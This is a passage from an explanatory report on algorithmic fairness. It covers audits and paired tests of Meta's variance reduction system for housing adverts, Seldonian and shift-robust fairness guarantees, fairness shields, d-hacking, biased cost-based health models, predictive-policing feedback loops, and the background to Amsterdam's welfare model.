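The settlement did not require every advert to stay within the limit. It set targets for coverage, which is the share of housing adverts whose variance is at most 10%, and a second share for 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse reported these results for the first period, which ended in April 2023, and for May to August 2024:

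| Measure and limit | First target | First result | Final target | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including separate ones for all adverts with at least 300 impressions. Between May and August 2024, 93.7% of those adverts were within 10% for sex, against a target of 90.2%, and 83.8% were within 10% for estimated race, against a target of 80.1%.

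Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from Meta's totals for each advert and got exactly the same figures. It also ran Meta's procedure on artificial data and tested the worst case, in which every advert with doubtful records had failed. Racial coverage for adverts with at least 300 impressions then fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

These checks make an arithmetic mistake by Meta unlikely. But Guidehouse relied on Meta for the counts, did not buy test adverts and received no information about costs. The reports also don't give the coverage Meta would have had without the system, so readers can't tell from them how much difference the system made.

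### An independent test with paired adverts

Imana and colleagues measured the system's effect by buying each advert twice, once with the system and once without. They switched the system on by declaring an advert to be about housing. Meta may reject real housing adverts that aren't declared, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, and falsely declared one copy of each to be about housing.

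The researchers targeted people from North Carolina's voter register, which records race and sex. Meta reports the regions where an advert appeared, so they chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, then used the regional figures to work out the audience's racial make-up. Each list had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advert ran for a day with a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. They tested each of six adverts three times for each of two attributes, making 36 paired tests.

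| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race tests with variance below 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Race tests with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

For race, the system clearly worked by the settlement's measure. For sex, there was little to correct, because variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 tests. If ordinary housing adverts behave similarly, much of Meta's high coverage for sex may not be due to the system.

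Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios that serve as the tests' baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of all the adverts that ran with the system. This assumes that the system steers towards the right target, which favours the system in the comparison. Meta could match more white than Black voters to accounts, which left audiences that were about 43% Black. This independent figure is near the estimated eligible ratio of 42%, so the estimate is probably close. The two copies of each advert ran on separate lists to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition.

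The system did much less for employment and credit adverts. Meta extended it to them voluntarily in October 2023, and Austin presented this as another step towards fairness in its advertising. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advert under each label, with three audiences:

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

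With the credit and employment labels, variance stayed above 10%, close to the uncorrected level. The test used only one advert, and a stereotyped one, so the size of the gap may not be typical. But Meta had no coverage targets to meet for these categories, and the most natural explanation is that it used looser settings where nobody could enforce stricter ones.

### The effect on reach and cost

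Each of the 36 paired tests ran two copies of an advert on the same budget, one with the system and one without. The system raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%, so average reach, the number of different people who saw the advert, fell by 9.8%.

You would expect some loss if the missing group costs more to reach. Suppose 1,000 impressions cost $4 among men and $6 among women. A budget of $24 buys 6,000 impressions if they all go to men, but only 4,800 if half go to each sex. Women gain 2,400 impressions, and someone who wants a fair audience might think that well worth the smaller total.

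In six tests with the hair product advert, the system reduced the number of Black people or women who saw it, as intended. But in four of them, fewer people in the other group saw it too. The gap closed without either group gaining, which is known as levelling down. In a fifth test, substantially fewer people in one group saw the advert, without a corresponding increase in the other.

The settlement does not prevent a platform from levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by showing an advert to fewer people in the group it reaches more. If an advert reaches 600 people in one group and 400 in another of the same size, the platform can add 200 people to the second or remove 200 from the first. If each person sees the advert once, the variance is zero either way. Imana and colleagues cite simulations in which fairness rules for adverts risked levelling down unless the rules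 also kept the total number of impressions from falling. They suggest adding such a condition, or having Meta share the extra cost with advertisers.

### What the targets leave out

The variance formula counts impressions, so one person seeing an advert many times counts the same as many people each seeing it once. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has half the impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women learned about the home or the job. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

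Coverage has a similar flaw, because an advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The final target for race allows 19% of adverts to exceed the 10% limit, and Meta may choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed 32,867 US political adverts from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. A few large campaigns accounted for most of them:

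| Adverts outside the limit | Share of impressions, if chosen at random | Share of impressions, if the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

Meta could therefore meet the 10% target for race while leaving almost four-fifths of impressions uncorrected, but there is no evidence that it did. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300, though 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign. Housing adverts may also be less concentrated than political ones. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would remove the doubt.

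The system also covers only two of the seven characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system does not address disability, national origin or combinations such as race and sex. An advert could therefore meet both limits while reaching very few Black women, like the earlier model that was fair by race and by sex but not by both at once.

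### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The auction can still favour users who are cheaper to reach or more likely to respond within each campaign, but it can't move money between groups. They compared this with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 tests.

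In the vast majority of tests, splitting the budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women for the same money. At least part of the higher cost of Meta's system is therefore not needed to achieve balance. However, the tests did not compare the split campaigns with uncorrected ones, so balancing the audience may still add some cost.

The comparison also favoured splitting because the researchers knew each voter's recorded race, while Meta would have to rely on estimates. Advertisers couldn't split campaigns themselves, because Meta bans targeting by sex for these adverts and most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. Meta could do it for them, as it already divides budgets automatically for other purposes. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views, and the number of campaigns multiplies with every attribute added. Splitting also assigns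 people to campaigns openly by race and sex, so it could face the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement bound Meta for four years, until 27 June 2026. The court docket showed no extension or early termination as of November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Unless the parties later agreed to an extension, no court order has required Meta to run the system, meet the targets or report its results since June 2026.

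Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what would happen to the system afterwards. In mid-July 2026, the web page where Meta had posted updates on the system did not mention the end of oversight. In August, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* still required advertisers to label housing, employment and financial adverts and to use only approved targeting options. The financial category had replaced the narrower credit category for US adverts in January 2025, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*. These rules limit what advertisers can choose, but they do not show whether Meta still adjusts bids, or how strongly.

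Meta had to report results every four months, but in December 2025 the Justice Department's web page on the case still listed only five reviews. The last covered May to August 2024, well before the deadline. Later reviews may exist that were not published on that page.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. In the settlement, the government gave up its claims up to June 2022 and promised not to bring a new case over the same allegations during the four years. After that, the government could in principle sue over how Meta has delivered adverts since the settlement, but it would need evidence of skew, which Meta no longer has to supply figures to show. Outside researchers can still run paired tests like those of Imana and colleagues, which need only an ordinary advertising account, a voter register and a modest budget.

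## From 2019: bounds that must hold for new people and changed populations

A model can meet a bound on the data used to build it and still violate it on new data. This happened in Cotter and colleagues' test on census data, even though the training and test data came from the same population. The model had partly fitted chance patterns in its training sample, which a larger sample or a stricter test can guard against. A bound can also fail because the population changes, as when a lender moves into a new region. A test on the old data then helps only if someone can say what kind of change to expect.

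### An algorithm that may refuse to return a model

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed that a training algorithm should return a model only after a statistical test that the model meets its bound on new people. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g, which is above zero when the model breaks the bound, and a largest acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

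P(g(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

If the gap in selection rates may be at most 5 points, g is the gap minus 0.05. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It splits the data. One version uses 20% to choose a model and keeps 80% for the test.
2. In candidate selection, it uses the smaller part to find one model that predicts well and seems likely to pass. To avoid optimism, it doubles the margin of error that the test will apply.
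3. In the safety test, it measures g on the larger part and adds a margin for chance.
4. If the total is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise, it answers "no solution found".

The split is essential because a model chosen for looking fair on some data will tend to look fair when tested on the same data. The algorithm may refuse because the user has too little data or has asked for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting measures at once. The University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety* explains that δ cannot be zero because an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

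With δ at 5%, the guarantee limits the share of datasets, not of individual people, for which the algorithm fails. If 100 organisations each ran the algorithm on their own sample, at most about five should get a model that breaks the bound. Refusing to return a model counts as a success. If only ten of the 100 got a model, five of those ten could break the bound without contradicting the guarantee, so a buyer also needs to know how often the algorithm refuses.

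### How much data the test needs

The margin in the safety test depends mainly on the number of test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin that holds for any true rate. With n independent cases, the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at most δ. At 95% confidence, this is 0.039 for 1,000 cases and 0.012 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

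Testing a gap between two groups requires more data than testing a single rate. The test must set an upper and a lower limit on each group's rate, and each of these four limits can use only a quarter of the 5% risk.

| Test cases per group | Margin for one rate | Margin for the gap | Largest measured gap that passes a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 9.4 points | None |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |
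| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |

With 1,000 people per group, even a model with no measured gap fails. Any model needs at least about 3,500 per group to pass. This is a serious obstacle for small minorities, for whom an organisation may have only a few hundred records.

Student's t-test gives smaller margins, about 2.6 points for a 40% rate measured on 1,000 cases. But it assumes the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it quasi-Seldonian. In their simulated hiring task, the strict algorithm needed about 300,000 past applicants before it returned a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and kept its failure rate below 5%.

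### The test on Brazilian students

The main test on real data used records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. The task was to predict each student's average grade over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. The bound limited the difference between women's and men's average prediction errors to 0.05. A negative difference means the method underrated women relative to men.

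| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a small penalty on the difference | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty ten times larger | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with the small penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with the larger penalty | 0.01 |

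The larger penalty did nearly as well as the quasi-Seldonian method, but a user would have had to guess its size, and Thomas and colleagues estimated that it would still break the limit more than 5% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian models were slightly less accurate overall. The quasi-Seldonian method returned a solution in every run, but this is weak evidence of reliability because each run left out only one student, so all the runs used almost the same data.

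A second experiment tested reliability better. The algorithms now had to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and the researchers drew 250 random training sets of each size. Using five fairness measures, they compared their Seldonian algorithms with two earlier algorithms, Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method, and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues. The Seldonian algorithms broke the bound in fewer than 5% of trials for every measure and training-set size. Each of the other two exceeded that rate for some measures, and with small training sets they often did so even on the measure they were designed for.

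The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since neither was built for all five measures and neither has the option of returning no model. The Seldonian algorithms often returned no model when data were scarce, and some of the models they did return were less accurate. With enough data, their models were about as accurate as the best alternatives. The bounds were also loose, at 15 points for selection rates and 20 for true positive rates, and tighter bounds would have required data on more students.

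### Guarantees for data that others will use

An organisation may not know what its data will be used to predict. For example, it might convert CVs into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, and supply them to many employers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the Seldonian approach to this case in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Their method limits the gap in selection rates for every yes-or-no model anyone might later build on the embeddings.

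Nobody can test every future model, so they test the worst one. The largest possible gap comes from a model that uses the embeddings to guess each person's group and selects everyone it places in one of them. If it guesses correctly for 55% of each group, it selects 55% of one and 45% of the other, a gap of 10 points. They proved that, for two groups,

gap = |covariance of decision and group| / variance of group

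This link is exact, unlike the one Zafar and colleagues relied on, because it uses the decisions themselves. The algorithm trains a model, called an adversary, to predict each person's group. It then runs the safety test on the adversary's predictions for people whose data was held out of training.

On three datasets with two or three tasks each, the method met its bounds with the required probability. Six other methods either broke them at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the algorithm uses only the best one it could train. A buyer with a stronger model might extract group information that the adversary could not. The bound also makes the embeddings less useful, because tightly limiting the difference in selection rates between groups rules out perfect predictions when their base rates differ widely.

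### Three ways a population can change

All these guarantees assume that new people come from the same population as the data. Researchers divide departures from this assumption by what stays the same:

- In demographic shift, the mix of groups changes, but people within each group are as before. A university might start to receive more applications from older students.
- In covariate shift, people's inputs change, but the chance of the outcome for a given set of inputs does not. A lender might expand into a region with lower incomes, where people with the same income and debts repay as often as elsewhere.
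- In base-rate shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but people with the outcome look the same as before, and so do people without it. A disease might spread in one group without any change in its symptoms.

A change in who applies can widen the gap between a model's selection rates for men and women, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a university's model selects 50% of younger men, younger women and older men, but only 30% of older women. If a tenth of applicants of each sex are older, the model selects 50% of men and 48% of women overall, a gap of 2 points. If half of each sex are older the next year, it still selects 50% of men but only 40% of women, and the gap grows to 10 points.

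### Shifty: preparing for a different mix

The university could have predicted this gap from its old data, which already contained the selection rate for older women. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shifty algorithm, which adds this prediction to the safety test by weighting each test case by its group's expected future share divided by its present share. Older applicants get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and younger ones 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, so the weighted selection rate for women is 40%.

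If the user can give only a range for each group's future share, Shifty searches those ranges for the mix of groups that gives the worst result and tests the model against it. In either case, large weights make the result less certain, because it then depends heavily on a few people. With the weights above, 10,000 test cases give roughly the precision of 3,600 unweighted ones.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult census data and the Brazilian student records. In the student tests, the bound limited bias by sex while the racial makeup of the population changed. In one simulated shift, a racial group that made up 0.6% of the training data grew to 30%. Shifty kept its failure rate within 5% in all the experiments. Fairlearn, ordinary Seldonian algorithms and other methods that ignored the shift, or assumed a different kind, broke their bounds more often in at least some experiments.

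In the three student experiments with tight bounds on error rates, Shifty usually returned no solution. This was probably correct, since every competing method returned models that broke those bounds too often. A later reproduction with the original code confirmed the fairness guarantee but could not confirm that Shifty does not reduce accuracy.

Shifty needs no data from the new population, but it depends on two assumptions that the old data cannot confirm. The user must name the right attribute and a range that contains its true future share, and the mix of people within each group must stay the same. If older applicants have different grades in the new year than in the previous one, the weights give the wrong answer.

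### When the base rate changes

Under base-rate shift, the choice of measure largely decides whether a bound survives. A group's selection rate is

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If qualified people look the same as before, and so do unqualified people, the model's error rates stay the same and only p changes. Equalized odds therefore continues to hold. Statistical parity and equal precision can fail.

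Suppose the share of qualified people in group B of the original hiring example falls from 30% to 20%:

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 32% |
| Ratio to A's selection rate | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 63.2% | 50% |

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that a fixed model that does better than chance in each group cannot satisfy statistical parity both before and after such a shift, unless the groups' selection rates happen to change by the same amount. An organisation that must meet a parity bound therefore has to keep adjusting its thresholds.

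Their method does this without waiting to learn who in the new population is qualified. First, it estimates the new base rate, for example by solving the equation above for p. If the employer sees that the model now selects 32% of B, then

p = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20

Next, it corrects each person's score for the new base rate. An applicant from B with a score of 50% under the old rate gets 37% under the new one. Finally, it sets a threshold for each group so that all groups have equal selection rates.

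In tests on the Adult data, with base rates that the researchers changed by resampling, the method reduced the gap in selection rates a great deal:

| Change in base rates | Gap without adjustment | Gap with adjustment | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Groups become more alike | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |

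Most of the benefit may come from the last step, resetting the thresholds. On artificial data, the gap was 10.6 points without adjustment, 2.3 with only that step, and 2.0 with the full method. Meeting the parity bound also widened the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15, which is expected because the measures conflict.

Resampling guaranteed that the method's main assumption held. In real use, B's selection rate might fall because qualified people from B had begun to write their CVs differently and the model had become worse at recognising them. The equation would then wrongly imply that fewer people from B were qualified. The method also requires the group of every new person and a separate threshold for each group, so it faces the legal objections described earlier.

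### Evidence from real changes

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, asked how far a gap could widen if an organisation knew only the size of a shift. For base-rate shift and two groups, they showed that the gap in selection rates can grow by at most

B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B₁ and B₂ are the largest possible changes in each group's base rate. In the hiring example, if either base rate could move by 5 points, the gap of 12 points could grow by 6 at most. A more accurate model has a larger difference between its two rates, so its selection rates are more sensitive to such a shift.

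They compared their limits with about 1.6 million US census survey records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Within states, the change over those years looked mostly like base-rate shift. For models trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data, the formula for that shift overestimated how much the gap between men and women grew, but gave the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and the corresponding formula was useful only for some thresholds. A limit that is too high can still be a safe warning, but it may lead an organisation to reject an acceptable model.

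Medical evidence is less encouraging. Jessica Schrouff and colleagues studied models that identify skin conditions and models that use patient records to predict long hospital stays. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that a correction worked as intended where the researchers developed it, but made fairness slightly worse in the new setting. Moving a model between clinics often involves several kinds of shift at once, while the available methods need strong assumptions about a single kind. Amsterdam's welfare model showed the same problem in the field, as it looked balanced in tests but was biased again in its live pilot.

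### Keeping the overall selection rate stable

A change in the mix of protected groups raises a further problem even when nobody within them changes. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, it selects 60% of people where the groups are equal in size, but only 48% where the second group makes up four-fifths. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, treat this sensitivity as the definition of unfairness. If π is the second group's share and r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, then

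overall rate = r₁ + π × (r₂ − r₁)

The slope of this line is the gap in selection rates, so statistical parity means the overall rate does not depend on the mix. The gap stays the same at every mix. A method that only limits the gap can still leave the overall rate far from what the organisation planned, which matters if the organisation has a fixed number of places or inspectors.

Their method trains about 30 models on differently weighted data and combines them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target for every plausible mix. They trained it on income data from California and tested it in 11 other states with different racial compositions. In every state, its rate was closer to the target than those of the other methods. The rate still varied somewhat, because the states differed in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data, the method also lost more accuracy than the other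 methods when the parity bound was tight.

The methods make different assumptions about the change:

| Method | What may change | What must stay the same | What the user must supply about the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian test, Thomas and colleagues | Nothing | The whole population | Nothing |
| Shifty, Giguere and colleagues | Mix of groups | Inputs and outcomes within each group | Future shares, or a range for them |
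| Limits on growth, Chen and colleagues | Inputs or base rates | The link between inputs and outcomes, in the matching direction | The largest possible change |
| Threshold correction, Asiaee and Aryan | Base rates in each group | Inputs of people with the same group and outcome | Inputs and groups of new people |
| Stable overall rate, Taturyan and colleagues | Mix of protected groups | Inputs and outcomes within each group | A plausible range of mixes |

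### Fairness shields

An organisation that does not trust any of these assumptions can correct decisions while the model is in use, as Filip Cano and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Shields* (2025). A fairness shield is a program that monitors a model's decisions and overrides some of them so that the actual decisions meet a bound by a set time. The organisation specifies the bound, the deadline and the loss from each override, such as the loss from rejecting a strong applicant.

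The shield plans backwards from the deadline. It rules out every final tally that would break the bound. For each earlier tally, it compares the cost of an override now with the expected cost of having to make more overrides later:

expected cost = average over the next person of min(cost of this decision + expected cost afterwards)

The minimum is over selecting and rejecting that person, and following the model's recommendation costs nothing.

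Planning ahead matters because a shield that waits too long has no choice about which decisions to override. Suppose an employer will see ten applicants from each group and the final selection rates must be within 10 points of each other, so the numbers selected can differ by at most one. With one applicant left in each group, the employer has selected six from A and four from B. It must now reject the last applicant from A and select the last one from B, regardless of how qualified they are. A shield could have done less harm by overriding a borderline decision earlier.

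A limit on selection rates holds even if the population changes, because the shield counts real decisions and does not need a forecast to meet the limit. A wrong forecast makes the overrides more disruptive than necessary. But a short deadline forces the shield to correct differences due to chance. If a model selects 40% of each group on average and each group has 50 applicants, the rates will differ by more than 10 points about a quarter of the time. The shield would then override the decisions of a model that is unbiased by this measure.

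The computation also grows quickly with the number of decisions. A complete table of possible tallies for two groups has about 4.6 million entries for 100 decisions and 42 billion for 1,000. Cano and colleagues therefore offer three further algorithms that enforce the bound repeatedly over shorter periods, with different compromises between computing time and the penalty for overriding decisions. All of them need each person's group at the time of the decision, and they change the result because of it. A US employer would probably find this no easier to defend than separate thresholds.

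### Unstable results and selective reporting

Fairness results can vary even when the population and the data stay the same. Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues found in 2023 that fairness measures for neural networks differed widely between training runs, mainly because each run shuffled the training examples differently. Predictions varied most for under-represented groups. Changing the order for a single pass through the data could change the accuracy for one group while barely affecting overall accuracy.

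Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern took this further in *One Model Many Scores*, presented at the 2024 conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They listed the choices that developers usually make without comment when building and testing a model, and calculated fairness for every combination. Their example was predicting who had public health insurance in the United States. The same model got very different fairness scores depending only on choices about the test, such as whom to include and how to group people by race. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by changing only how it is tested.

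At the same conference, Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall named the wider danger "d-hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks significant. It can happen without bad intent. US employers have a legal reason to search for the model with the least adverse impact, and a model chosen from a large search may have done best in the test only by chance.

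For example, suppose a developer trains ten models that each select about 40% of people and have a true gap of 7 percentage points between groups, then tests each on a fresh sample of 500 people per group. A single model has about a 26% chance of showing a gap below 5 points, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 95%.

A simple statistical correction for this is to divide the permitted risk of error by roughly the number of candidates, as Thomas and colleagues do in one of their algorithms, which tests several candidates on the same data. With ten models, each must then pass at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 cases rises from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points. The developer could also choose a model first and then test it once on data not used to make the choice. An outside auditor who sees only the winning result can do neither, because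 the correction depends on how many models and tests the developer tried.

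## From 2019: models trained on past decisions, and Amsterdam's welfare trial

The bounds on error rates described so far rely on comparing a model's decisions with recorded outcomes. If the records measure the wrong thing, a model can meet such a bound and still pass over the people who most need help. More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. In the best-known example, a model used in US hospitals predicted spending instead of illness.

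### Health spending in place of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use commercial models to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used model at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

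The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost is a plausible stand-in for illness, since sick people need more care, but unequal access means that less money goes to Black patients who are equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The averages for the whole sample show the same pattern:

| | White patients | Black patients |
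|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Yearly cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Share of the records | 88% | 12% |
| Share of the programme | 82% | 18% |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but cost only 12% more.

The usual measures of fairness would not have detected this. Black patients made up 12% of the records and 18% of the programme, so a test for statistical parity would have shown that they were over-represented, and enforcing parity would have reduced their share of places.

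Equalized odds would not have helped either. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are seriously ill. In group A, 160 of the 200 have high costs, but in group B only 80 do, because the others can't get care. A model that predicts high costs perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, yet it finds 80% of the seriously ill in A and 40% in B.

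To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They took the finding to the model's manufacturer, which confirmed it on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they trained a model on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure according to Chicago Booth, and by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The improvement came from changing what the model predicted, without any limit on differences between groups. The new target may still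 understate need, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

### Decisions that produce their own data

The hospital had health records for patients whether or not the model selected them. In policing, however, a model's predictions can determine which crimes enter the data, because officers discover incidents only where they patrol.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this feedback loop in 2016 with PredPol, software that Los Angeles and other US cities used to decide where to send police. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each incident temporarily raising the predicted risk of others in the same area. Lum and Isaac applied it to drug crime in Oakland, California, and estimated the true pattern of drug use from public health data. According to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017),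 newly discovered incidents moved the predictions away from the true crime rate and repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports that these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple model. An officer picks one of two districts at random, with odds proportional to each district's recorded incidents, and adds any new incident to the count. They want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

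Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of patrols in district A and 20% in district B, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. The records start with ten incidents in each district. On average, B's count then grows by twice the percentage that A's does, which gives

B's count = (A's count)² / 10

| Patrols so far | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | Share of patrols going to B |
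|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 600 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |
| 19,800 | 190 | 3,610 | 95% |

The split is correct after about 250 patrols, but then keeps shifting toward B. B's higher count leads to more patrols there, which find more incidents, and A eventually gets almost none.

Even a small difference in crime has this effect. Ensign and colleagues proved that with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second district tends to 100%. The proof does not cover how long this takes. If each district started with ten incidents, it would take about 290,000 patrols in total, on average, before the second was receiving twice as many as the first. PredPol sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions instead of choosing areas in proportion to their predictions, which would probably speed up the loop.

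If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the starting records. With one incident on record in each district, every split is equally likely. With 20 in A and 10 in B, A will on average keep two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely, although it has no more crime than B.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. In the example with rates of 10% and 20%, if these reports follow the true rates and carry half the weight in the data, B's share settles at 73%. If they carry a tenth of the weight, it settles at 91%.

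Ensign and colleagues also showed how to stop the loop without changing the software, by filtering the incidents that enter it. The filter corrects for how often officers visited each place. After 600 patrols in the example, officers had found 20 new incidents on 200 patrols in A and 80 on 400 patrols in B. Dividing incidents by patrols gives the true rates of 10% and 20%. This assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate everywhere. If they stop and search people more readily in one district, the corrected rate will still be wrong.

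### A fairness rule that lowers credit scores

A bound can also worsen the effect of decisions on the people they concern. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how one round of decisions changes a group's prospects. They found that common fairness criteria do not generally improve those prospects and can harm a group that an unconstrained model would have left better off.

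Lending shows how. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If the chance of repayment is r, the expected change is

50 × r − 100 × (1 − r) = 150 × r − 100

which is positive only when r is above two-thirds. A bank makes a profit on borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Of every 100 people in group B, 10 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to 60% of group A.

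| Rule | Loans per 100 people in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 10 | +3.5 |
| B's rate at least half of A's | 30 | +4.5 |
| Statistical parity | 60 | −3.0 |

A loose bound helps B more than the bank's own rule does. Full parity requires the bank to lend to 30 people who are as likely to default as to repay, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains.

The conclusion depends on the bank's estimates being right. If the people with an estimated 50% chance of repaying actually repay 70% of the time, parity raises B's average score by 6 points. Liu and colleagues likewise found that fairness criteria help in more situations under a natural form of measurement error. To know whether parity would help, a bank therefore has to find out whether it underestimates the group's chance of repaying.

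*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduced a method that limits the delayed effect directly. The user chooses a measure of how each person fares after a decision, such as their credit score a year later, and sets a bound on it in the same form as for a Seldonian algorithm. The method can enforce ordinary fairness measures at the same time. But it needs records of what happened after an earlier model's decisions, and many organisations don't collect these.

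### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

The training data for Amsterdam's welfare model came from people whom city staff had already chosen to investigate, so both the labels and the sample depended on past decisions. The city knew the risks from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

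According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud ranked recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city later suspended the system.

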